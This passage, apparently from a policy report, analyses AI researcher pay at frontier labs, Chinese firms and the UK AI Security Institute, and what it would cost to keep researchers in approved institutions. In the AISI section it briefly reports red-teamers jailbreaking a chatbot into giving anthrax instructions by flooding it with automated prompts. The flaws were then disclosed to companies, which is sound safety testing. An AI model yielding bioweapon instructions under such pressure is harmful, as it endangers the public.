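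The typical researcher's award could be above or below the $1.5 million average. A few very large awards may have raised the average, but if 40 people, 1% of the staff, each received $30 million in shares, they would account for $1.2 billion of the $6 billion, and everyone else would still average about $1.2 million. The average may also understate researchers' awards, because the 4,000 include people in sales and customer support, who presumably get smaller awards.

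OpenAI's British subsidiary provides a second, better-documented estimate, because British companies must file annual accounts. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*, an article on a Spanish technology site, summarises the accounts for 2025. The London office had an average of 110 employees and spent £87 million on wages, £168 million on shares and £2.8 million on pensions and benefits. That is about £2.3 million per employee, or roughly $3 million, and 109% more than in 2024. Wages alone averaged £794,000, well above the highest base salary in the American filings, so they probably include large bonuses. These averages cover sales, marketing and government affairs staff as well as researchers.

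Both sets of numbers describe what OpenAI pays its staff. For those employees, P is what Anthropic, Google or Meta would pay them, which usually can't be observed. But OpenAI raised its pay because rivals were hiring its staff away, so P is unlikely to be far from what OpenAI pays.

### The gap between industry and universities

Most AI researchers do not work at a frontier lab. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked published papers to US Census Bureau employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Over that period, annual earnings at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, measured in 2015 dollars. The gap between the two grew from roughly $300,000 to $1.5 million.

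The true gap at the top was probably larger. The records count shares when they vest and options when employees exercise them, but leave out unexercised options and any later gains on shares employees keep. The data also end a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and four years before Meta's hiring campaign. In 2025 prices, $1.94 million is about $2.6 million, so the average OpenAI employee's pay in 2025 was not far from a level that only 1 in 100 AI researchers in American industry had reached four years earlier.

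Ordinary researchers earned far less. Akcigit and colleagues found that between 2011 and 2021, men who did AI research in industry averaged $158,000 and women $113,000, using a type of average that gives less weight to very high earners. They also found that academics who moved to a company were earning 63% more after three years than those who moved to another university. For a typical university researcher, then, P was perhaps one and a half times their current pay, and the fivefold ratio at the 99th percentile applies to very few.

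Relatively few AI researchers left universities in any one year, even as the pay gap grew. About 2.2% moved to industry each year before the rise in the 2010s, and 3.4% did by the early 2020s. Some of the others surely preferred university life, but many may never have had an offer. Companies use published papers to help them choose whom to approach. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that papers at AI conferences predict a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university job. Companies can therefore find people to hire through the same public record that would help a government find the relevant researchers.

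### Pay in China

Any agreement between the United States and China would also have to keep Chinese researchers in approved institutions. Their pay is lower than at American frontier labs but has risen quickly. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report based on interviews that recruiters and researchers gave to the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, describes several tiers. At an exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, they look like this:

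| Group | Yearly package | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A few people in each company's model team | over 100 million yuan | over $14 million |
| 10 to 20 well-known people in each large company | over 10 million yuan | over $1.4 million |
| Dozens of top new graduates in each company | 5 million yuan or more | $700,000 or more |
| Ordinary researchers who work on models | 2 to 3 million yuan | $280,000 to $420,000 |

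One researcher at a large company said that 2 million yuan had become the minimum an ordinary colleague would accept, up from 1 million a year earlier. Doctoral interns in the most sought-after areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Two years earlier, the average doctoral intern made 10,000 yuan a month.

ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives similar figures for the second tier. Specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), DeepSeek or Moonshot AI routinely get 10 million yuan or more in cash and shares. For senior researchers at DeepSeek, recruiters say an outside offer below 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, is no longer competitive. That is close to what OpenAI spends per person in London. These figures may be too high, since recruiters usually earn a percentage of the salaries they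 negotiate.

Not every Chinese company pays like this. MiniMax, a model developer listed in Hong Kong, spent an average of about $203,000 per employee in 2025, according to World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*. The newspaper also quotes a person familiar with ByteDance's model team as saying it tries to offer 50% more when a candidate has offers from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, P for an American researcher already includes bids from China.

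### Where pay stood in late 2026

Meta's campaign raised pay at companies that lost people or feared losing them. OpenAI gave out more shares than its competitors, let new employees' options vest sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Its share awards totaled $4.4 billion in 2024, according to The Information, and about $6 billion in 2025.

High pay did not stop researchers from moving. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites data showing that Meta, the highest bidder, hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, though those who left may not have been the ones with the enormous packages. The column also reports that the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years. This is weaker evidence of disloyalty than it seems, because Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150%. When a group grows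 that much in a year, at least 60% of its members are new even if nobody leaves.

Senior researchers can also start companies. Calcalist reported in September 2026 that Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and three senior colleagues had left to do so. For researchers like these, the best outside offer comes from investors and has no fixed yearly value.

Share listings are the biggest open question about pay, because OpenAI and Anthropic have paid their staff largely in shares of private companies, which employees can't sell on a stock exchange. They usually have to wait until the company arranges a sale to investors. Until then, a share is valued at the price investors agreed to in the last funding round. Ordinary employees of a startup can also end up with nothing if a larger company hires the founders and licenses the technology without buying the startup. A dollar of salary from a public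 institute may therefore be worth more to a researcher than a dollar of private shares.

A stock market listing would remove most of that difference. Fortune reported in February 2026 that OpenAI planned to list later that year, and that a listing near its reported valuation of $830 billion could make thousands of employees multimillionaires. This would affect the staying condition.

First, unvested shares could become worth much more. An employee one year into a $6 million grant that vests evenly over four years has $4.5 million left, or $1.5 million a year. If the share price doubles, the remainder is worth $9 million, or $3 million a year, and the employee becomes more expensive to hire. If the price halves, the employee becomes cheaper to hire.

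Second, the shares that have already vested would turn into cash. Someone with $10 million in savings may care less about the next million and more about what they work on. This wealth would not lower P, but it could raise M, the non-pay value of a post. So the year or two after a large listing might be a good time for a public institute to recruit, though many researchers might also retire or start companies then.

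Epoch AI expects pay for the best researchers to keep rising as more people use AI and each researcher directs more AI systems, but 宁 thinks the premium will last only as long as the companies have cash. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026. Amazon's spending was about to exceed the cash its business brought in, and technology companies were issuing about 70% more debt than a year earlier. If income from AI fell short of expectations, the companies would have to cut back, and offers could fall quickly.

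### Why companies pay so much

A researcher can earn a hundred times as much as a colleague without being a hundred times better. Epoch AI explains this with the "superstar effect", an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. It arises when one person's work can reach a huge market and several less able people cannot replace the best one. AI research meets both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, so an improvement to the model behind it reaches all of them.

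The second condition holds because even the richest labs have limited computing power. Suppose a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets useful results from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring a second very good researcher does not help much, because the lab can still run only ten experiments and would probably get the same two useful results.

How much a researcher is worth depends on the size of the computing budget. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and one person's decisions make that computing 1% more productive, that person is worth $100 million a year to the company, which is more than Deitke's average yearly pay. At a public institute with a computing budget of $100 million, the same 1% is worth $1 million. Even if the institute paid the researcher that full amount, it would be offering a hundredth of what the company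 could afford. Nobody has measured whether the best researchers make a difference of 1%, and Epoch AI says it knows of no good way to measure researcher quality. But when a company spends billions on chips, even an uncertain improvement can justify a very large salary.

Companies also pay for what researchers have already learned. The people 36Kr interviewed call this the "recipe": how large to make a model, how to mix the training data, and which tricks work. A complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, and a new hire can tell the company which experiments to skip. In 2024 ByteDance paid around 10 million yuan a year for Zhou Chang, who had led work at Alibaba on models that handle images and video as well as text. People in the industry say he helped ByteDance make rapid progress in the field, which led to its successful video model, Seedance.

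Few people have this kind of experience. One recruiter told 36Kr that about 200 people in China could lead the large-scale training of a new model. A Korean newspaper article by 이, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, quotes an American recruiter who estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can build and release such models. Neither recruiter explains how they counted. Their estimates cover a smaller group than the thousands or tens of thousands of experts in MIRI's draft treaty, and the high pay goes to this smaller group.

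Training recipes go out of date, however, so a researcher who spends two years on permitted work, away from the largest models, knows less and less about how companies currently train them. The part of P paid for secrets should shrink as a result, while the part paid for good judgement might not. A redirection programme might therefore cost less for each researcher who stays beyond the first year or two.

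Hiring one person can also bring in others. After Pang left Apple, several members of his team followed him to Meta. His core team had only 50 to 60 people. About a dozen important AI researchers and engineers left Apple that year. Meta may have offered Pang some of the $200 million because hiring him would help it recruit his colleagues.

The last reason is that a company gains when its rivals lose. 宁 argues that buyers base their bids on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. Suppose a researcher would add $40 million a year to a company's profits, but would cost it $25 million a year by working for a rival. The company should be willing to pay up to $65 million a year. Epoch AI compares these companies to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to be a fraction of a second faster than each other, with almost no benefit to society.

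Companies may be overpaying. Epoch AI raises the possibility that they misjudge how much researcher quality matters, and Meta was still trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more than a year after its hiring campaign began. A government that wants to keep researchers in approved institutions has to deal with the offers even if they are too high.

A national project or a treaty could change the conditions that produce these pay packages. If a national project took over all the American labs, there would no longer be any value in keeping a researcher from a domestic rival. A treaty that limited training runs everywhere would also make a researcher's judgement worth less, because researchers would have less computing power to use well.

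Even if every company stopped building frontier models, P would not fall to zero, because a public institute would still have to compete with trading firms, which value the same mathematical skills. These firms pay new PhDs in machine learning and related fields $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year, and sometimes $800,000, according to a recruiting firm cited in The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*. Experienced researchers could presumably ask for more.

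## Researchers who turned down more money

In the summer of 2025, some researchers refused offers from Meta that would have made them very rich. These refusals are the most direct evidence on M, the non-pay value of a post. But most of these researchers owned shares in companies whose value was rising fast, and several took another offer within a year.

### The refusals at Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and more than 20 of her OpenAI colleagues followed her. *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg tried to buy the startup. When Murati said no, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. His main target was Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder. Meta reportedly offered him up to $1.5 billion, though the company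 disputes this. Tulloch refused, and none of his colleagues left either.

Wired reported that Meta had offered others at the startup $200 million to $500 million over four years, according to NDTV. Meta replied that it had made offers "only to a handful of people" there, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). If the figures are right, the smallest offer averaged $50 million a year.

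Most of the founding team left soon afterwards. Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, about two months after the press reported his refusal. A spokesperson for the startup said he left for personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, though Fortune (2026) repeated a report that Murati had told staff she had dismissed Zoph. By April, nine members of the founding group had left, five for Meta, three for OpenAI and one for Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). In July another co-founder, Lilian Weng, said the role was taking a toll on her health. Days later she was reportedly rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

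Some of them then moved again. In August 2026 Metz went from OpenAI to Meta (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*), and Zoph went from OpenAI to Google DeepMind (CNA, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*). Tulloch left Meta in September, after less than a year. Semafor's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) says he had put off leaving until the company launched its new models and assistant, so he may have felt some loyalty to the project even after deciding to go.

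Many of these moves took people back to a former employer. Tulloch had spent 11 years at Meta before he left for OpenAI in 2023 (杨, 2026, *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*). Zoph had worked at Google for six years. The two researchers Meta is known to have hired from Anthropic by August 2025 were also former Meta employees. People probably find it easier to return to colleagues they know, and a new public institute would not have this advantage.

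Tulloch also had to choose between pay and mission in 2016, when the sums were smaller. OpenAI was then a new nonprofit that offered recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, and Tulloch was earning $800,000 at Facebook. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut. Tulloch stayed at Facebook. If OpenAI's usual terms were the best he could get, moving would have cut his pay by $500,000 a year, which was more than the extra value he placed on OpenAI's mission and colleagues. He joined OpenAI seven years later, after ChatGPT had become a success and the company's valuation had risen sharply.

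An approved institution would look more like OpenAI in 2016 than like Thinking Machines in 2025. It would offer a mission and modest salaries, and probably no shares that could make its staff rich.

### How much a refusal shows

Suppose a researcher earns $5 million a year and refuses a job that pays $50 million. If there are no obstacles to moving, the staying condition implies that M is at least $45 million a year. A public institute would not have to pay much to keep such a researcher.

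But most of the $5 million is probably shares, valued at the price investors last paid. Suppose the researcher gets $1 million a year in salary and $4 million in shares, and expects the share price to rise before selling. The lowest value of M that would explain the refusal then falls quickly:

| Expected share price | Expected yearly pay | Lowest M that explains the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | $5 million | $45 million |
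| 4 times today's | $17 million | $33 million |
| 10 times today's | $41 million | $9 million |
| 12.25 times today's | $50 million | $0 |

A fourfold rise in valuation would have seemed possible at Thinking Machines. Investors valued the company at $12 billion in July 2025, and by November it was reportedly discussing a new round at $50 billion.

A co-founder would need even less optimism to turn down an offer on financial grounds. Nobody has published the founders' stakes, but a 1% stake vesting over four years would be worth $30 million a year at a valuation of $12 billion. Meta's offer would still be higher at $50 million a year, but a founder who expected the company to be worth more than $20 billion could refuse it on financial grounds alone. Startups can also fail, so a cautious researcher would value the shares at less than their expected value, and M would have to be higher to explain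 the same refusal. It is impossible to say which effect was larger without knowing what people owned and what they expected.

A refusal also depends on what the researcher thinks of the company making the offer. According to NDTV, some people at Thinking Machines may have doubted the leadership of Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's new lab. Jin and Hagey report that OpenAI researchers who turned Meta down believed OpenAI was closest to building a system smarter than humans at most tasks. They also wanted to work at a smaller company and were wary of improving a product that depended on advertising. If someone would give up $20 million a year to avoid working for Meta, $20 million of the apparent M disappears when the offer comes from Google.

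Turning down an offer can also lead to a higher one. Meta doubled its offer to Matt Deitke after he declined the first, and OpenAI paid some of its staff to stay. The researchers who stayed at OpenAI may therefore have been comparing Meta's offer with a better package than they had when Meta first approached them.

Meta contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and had hired at least 10 by August 2025. No one has said how many of the 100 received a job offer rather than just a message from Zuckerberg, so the refusal rate could be well below 90%. None of the public refusals rules out an M close to zero. Tulloch's choice in 2016 suggests that even a researcher who was tempted by the mission might not take a 60% pay cut for it.

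### Retention at the labs

Anthropic provides better evidence, because it refused to match Meta's offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. According to OODA Loop, he added that employees were staying anyway. Jin and Hagey likewise report that Zuckerberg recruited fewer researchers from Anthropic than from OpenAI.

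Refusing to match outside offers also saves a lot of money. If Anthropic had raised one researcher's pay to $50 million a year and 200 colleagues had asked for the same, it would have had to find another $10 billion a year or justify paying them less. A government programme with a published pay scale would have the same problem.

The usual evidence for loyalty at Anthropic is a report from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. It found that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there at the end of their second year (Dataconomy, *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs*, 2025). Fortune (2026) reports later figures from Zeki, a company that collects data on AI talent, on how many researchers and advanced engineers each lab hired for every one who left.

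| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Zeki's figure for DeepMind is for the third quarter of 2026 and the figures for the other labs are for 2025.

SignalFire published its retention rates in May 2025, before Meta's campaign began, so they don't show whether people turned down Meta's money. The rates cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. They also measure retention at two years, halfway through an ordinary vesting schedule, so many of these people would have lost shares by leaving. At Anthropic, those shares had become far more valuable.

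The difference of two percentage points between Anthropic and DeepMind is also tiny. If Anthropic hired 150 people in the period, it amounts to three people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) similarly says of a later SignalFire report that Anthropic and OpenAI are too small and too young for their retention to be easy to judge.

Zeki's ratio of hires to departures is more recent, but it mostly measures growth. Two labs that each lose 50 of their 1,000 researchers in a year have the same departure rate, but if one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 to 1 and 2 to 1. The fall in DeepMind's ratio, from about 12 to 1 in 2023, could mean that more people left, that it hired fewer, or both.

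SignalFire's figures on moves between labs are a little more informative. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. SignalFire acknowledges that this is partly because Anthropic was new and growing. But its rivals also paid well, so Anthropic probably offered something besides pay, even if the chance to get cheap early shares also attracted people.

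### What scientists give up for the freedom to publish

Economists have measured M more carefully for biologists, whose pay is easier to observe. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. Companies that let their scientists publish offered 25% less on average than companies that did not.

Stern compared offers made to the same person. This matters because the best scientists tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom, so a comparison between different people would confuse the effect of freedom on pay with the effect of talent. Stern's result depends on removing these differences. It also holds when he leaves out university jobs, so the lower pay that comes with freedom is not just the familiar pay gap between universities and companies.

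A 25% discount would come to about $500,000 a year for an OpenAI research scientist who earns $2 million. For someone with an offer of $50 million, it would come to $12.5 million, and an institution would still have to pay $37.5 million. But biologists' salaries cover a narrow range, and nobody has tested whether the discount stays at 25% when pay is a thousand times higher. It might be closer to a fixed sum, since a biologist who gives up $25,000 a year to publish may not be willing to give up $12.5 million.

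A government that worries about dangerous AI research would probably restrict what its researchers publish, so many approved institutions would have to pay more instead of getting the discount. If a job with publishing pays $75,000 and an equally attractive job without it pays $100,000, an institution that takes away the right to publish has to raise pay by a third to stay as attractive.

*The Price of Silence* asked 1,400 junior life scientists to compare industry jobs that allowed publishing with otherwise similar jobs that restricted it. The amount they wanted for accepting the restrictions varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who saw publications mainly as a way to get ahead in their careers wanted less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. These were survey answers, so the scientists lost nothing by asking for more.

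The study also found that abler and better-trained scientists wanted more money to stop publishing, which could make a programme aimed mainly at the best people more expensive. But AI researchers at frontier labs already accept secrecy. Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, even discourages its staff from naming their employer on LinkedIn. Restrictions on publishing might therefore cost more when an institute recruits from universities than from companies.

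### Researchers who are already rich

The biologists in these studies were young and presumably not wealthy. Many AI researchers have made millions from shares, which could make them more willing to give up pay.

A common assumption in economics is that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Suppose a researcher will end up with wealth W by working for a public institute and W + D by working for a company, and that the institute's mission adds a fixed amount of satisfaction, m. The researcher is indifferent between the two when

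log(W + D) − log(W) = m

which gives D = (e^m − 1) × W. The sum a researcher will give up is proportional to their wealth. If someone with $1 million would give up $200,000 for the mission, someone with $20 million and the same feelings about the mission would give up $4 million.

By the same formula, rich researchers are harder to keep with money. A $200,000 retention bonus is just enough to outweigh a rival institute's mission for the first researcher, but the second needs $4 million. A rich researcher can also afford to resign over a small disagreement. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November 2025 after the company asked him to report to Wang. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he told the Financial Times. He then raised $1 billion for his own company, so he had a good alternative as well as savings.

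Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the clearest recent case of a researcher giving up money on principle. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he quit because he thought the companies were racing towards systems they might not be able to control. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received his first shares.

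The value of Coxon's shares is not public. If Anthropic had granted him $1.5 million a year, the average at OpenAI in 2025, he would have owned $750,000 in shares by staying two more months. But he still had shares in OpenAI, so he could probably afford to leave. Giving up the money also made his warning easier to believe because, as he told Mills, he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already received their shares.

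One person's resignation is not enough evidence of how wealth affects researchers in general, and the formula fails for anyone who plans to give their money away. For someone who intends to donate $20 million, the next $20 million can do about as much good as the first, so being rich does not make them much less interested in pay. Many of Anthropic's seven co-founders met through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and some lived in a group house where they debated how best to donate their wealth. All seven were still at the company in August 2025.

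### When the mission is the frontier work

These researchers stayed largely for the chance to work on the most advanced AI, which an approved institution might have to forbid. The OpenAI staff who refused Meta wanted to be at the company closest to its goal. Some of Meta's offers guaranteed access to the latest hardware. Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A treaty like MIRI's would almost certainly ban that work. In Israel too, AI researchers often choose an employer for its research problems, colleagues and computing resources, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026).

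Departures from frontier labs also support this objection, because few of the people who left changed their line of work. According to Zeki, 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. All nine founding members who had left Thinking Machines by April 2026 went to other companies that build frontier models.

The same devotion to the work that makes a researcher cheap to retain can therefore make them very expensive to redirect. Suppose, for simplicity, that share growth explains none of the decision by the researcher who earns $5 million to turn down $50 million. Suppose also that, of the $45 million a year in non-pay value, $30 million comes from working at the frontier and $15 million from colleagues and everything else. To recruit this person, a public institute that offers only permitted research would have to pay $35 million a year, even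 if it matched the colleagues and everything else. That is the researcher's present $5 million plus $30 million for giving up frontier work.

The objection is much weaker against a national project, because researchers there would still do frontier work. If the government controlled the largest computers, it might be the only employer that could offer such work, and M could be higher than at any company today. Researchers might still dislike the secrecy or the government's aims.

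A treaty that ended frontier research everywhere would also weaken the objection. If no lawful employer could offer frontier work, the researcher in the example would lose the $30 million of non-pay value whether or not they joined the institute. The objection is strongest when only one country restricts its researchers and frontier labs abroad keep hiring.

Not every researcher wants to do frontier work. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left it because of what he thought it would lead to, and that he called for more coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary pause. For someone with his views, frontier work is a drawback, and a public institute that forbids it might be more attractive than one that allows it. It is unknown how many researchers share these views strongly enough to change jobs.

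Others stay out of the labs because they think society needs experts elsewhere. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026) describes friends and colleagues leaving universities for companies whose staff use models months ahead of anything the public can see. Chandar and Frazier argue that if professors and students keep leaving, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Chandar is an economist at Stanford and Frazier a legal scholar at the University of Texas, so they probably gave up far less money than a leading model builder would. But a public institution can offer researchers the mission of helping to govern AI without letting anyone build a more powerful model.

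## The UK AI Security Institute

The British government has been recruiting AI researchers to its AI Security Institute since 2023. The institute tests advanced AI models, funds research on making them safer and advises ministers. It pays civil service rates plus a supplement, and competes for staff with companies that pay many times more.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, partly by sending it thousands of automated prompts. The team tells companies about such weaknesses so they can fix them.

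The institute grew from just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 to more than 100 by 2026. Several of its first leaders came from frontier labs. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director and later became chief scientist. The institute says it receives £66 million a year. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American equivalent was due to receive about $10 million that year.

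### A salary in two parts

The institute offered £85,000 to £135,000 for its first advertised jobs in 2023, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, The Stack reported. It can pay this much because it adds a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. It also keeps these posts outside the pay framework for the government's other digital and data specialists, on the grounds that they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

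An advert for the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, gives the current pay bands:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
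| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Staff receive the allowance with their salary and can spend it however they like. It differs from base salary mainly in that the institute makes no pension contribution on it. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to the pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. Including that contribution, the top package is worth about £167,000.

Only a few senior leaders earn more than £145,000, and many researchers earn much less. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a team that studies whether AI models hide their reasoning, listed the expected level as 4, or possibly 5 for an exceptional candidate. Someone with hands-on experience of large language models and a record of good research could therefore expect to earn about £90,000.

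The top rate is still £145,000, as it was in 2025. That year, the AI Security Institute's advert for a *Research Scientist* offered a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Staff at the top level gained about £1,700 a year in pension contributions but nothing in take-home pay. OpenAI's spending per employee in London more than doubled in 2025.

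A shortage of money only partly explains the pay ceiling. Paying 100 technical staff the top rate, with pensions, would cost £16.7 million a year, a quarter of the institute's budget. Doubling their pay would still leave half the budget for everything else, but the rest of the civil service would ask awkward questions about a public body that paid its researchers £290,000. Matching OpenAI's London average of about £2.3 million per employee would cost £234 million for the same 100 people, more than three times the whole budget.

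### How much staff give up

OpenAI's London office is the most convenient comparison because it hires in the same city. Someone who could earn its average package but takes the institute's top rate accepts a pay cut of about 93%, or nearly £2.2 million a year. The cut would still be 82% if OpenAI's shares were excluded.

Few of the institute's staff are likely to have had an offer like that. The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, but it gives no number and does not say how many years the packages covered. A salary of £145,000 (about $195,000) a year is about 80% less than a package of $4 million over four years, or $1 million a year.

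For others the sacrifice was probably small. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, says the technical staff came from universities and AI safety organisations as well as companies, and that many of them took a pay cut. Those who came from universities may have got a raise. In a study by Akcigit and colleagues, men doing AI research in American industry earned an average of $158,000 a year between 2011 and 2021, or roughly $212,000 in 2025 prices. The institute's top rate is about 8% below that, although a researcher at level 4 earns over 40% less. Salaries are generally lower in Britain than in the United States, so the usual gap between the institute's pay and British industry's is probably smaller.

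The discount therefore ranges from nothing to more than 90%, depending on what each person could have earned. The upper end is far larger than the 25% the biologists in Stern's study gave up.

But some of these people plan to stay for only a few years. According to The New York Times, some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". A researcher who expects to earn £2.3 million a year for a decade but spends two of those years at the institute gives up about £4.4 million, or 19% of those earnings. That is a smaller sacrifice than the biologists made. It might be even smaller if experience in government leads to better offers later, or larger if the researcher's knowledge of training methods goes out of date.

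A programme meant to keep people in approved institutions needs them to stay longer than two years. With two-year tours, it would have to replace half its staff every year, and most of those who left would presumably go back to the work it was supposed to oversee.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and a technology investor, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was reportedly close to a valuation of $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive". The size of his stake is not public, but $100,000 of shares at the earlier valuation would have grown to as much as $22.5 million, before dilution from later share issues. A researcher who came from a lab and still owned its shares would have a similar conflict when testing its models.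 If an institute requires recruits to sell such shares, the growth they expect to miss is part of the cost of taking the job, and salary comparisons leave it out.

### What the institute offers besides pay

In its adverts, the institute promises early access to frontier models, plenty of computing power, direct influence on how governments deal with AI, and the chance to publish. It also offers talented colleagues and freedom from pressure to release products. Young researchers can get responsibility early. Xander Davies, who came to the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, was leading a red team at 25.

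Influence seems to be the strongest attraction. Irving explains in his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), that he joined because the institute was part of a government. Within days he was helping to word the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. He says the institute has been his favourite job so far. He was also trying to recruit his successor, which gave him a reason to praise the job, but he had given up a post at DeepMind to take it.

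The institute has also drawn the prime minister's attention. In November 2026 its directors warned Andy Burnham in a letter that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it. He quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Few researchers at a company can expect a head of government to quote their conclusions. However, the institute has no power to regulate, so its staff depend on others to act on their findings.

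The institute's access to unreleased models is less secure, because it depends on American companies and the American government. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model. In September, Anthropic left the institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By 12 October the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

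The interruption was short, but it shows that a foreign government can lower M at a British institute. Because its pay is capped at £145,000, the institute could not raise salaries enough to make up for a lasting loss of access.

The institute's access to AI companies' work is also incomplete. The institute says it has privileged access to how companies develop their models, but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not learn how companies train the leading ones. Both could be true if companies explain their safety methods but not their training methods. A researcher who wants to know how the newest models work would still learn more at one of these companies.

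When Irving left DeepMind, he expected to give up most technical safety research for policy advice. He thought such research fitted better inside a company, which has larger experiments and full access to the internals of the newest models. He now thinks he was wrong. He writes that some work does go most smoothly in a company, but that labs pursue a fairly narrow range of approaches to safety, and independent researchers can try the others. If other people at the labs make the same mistake, they may undervalue permitted research until they have tried it. Irving is only one case, and he cared about safety before he moved, but his experience suggests that a redirection programme might benefit from offering trial periods or secondments.

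The institute also has priority access to government computers worth more than £1.5 billion. That is a lot for testing and safety research, but the figure covers a national programme that other researchers also use, and the largest companies spend far more on their own data centres.

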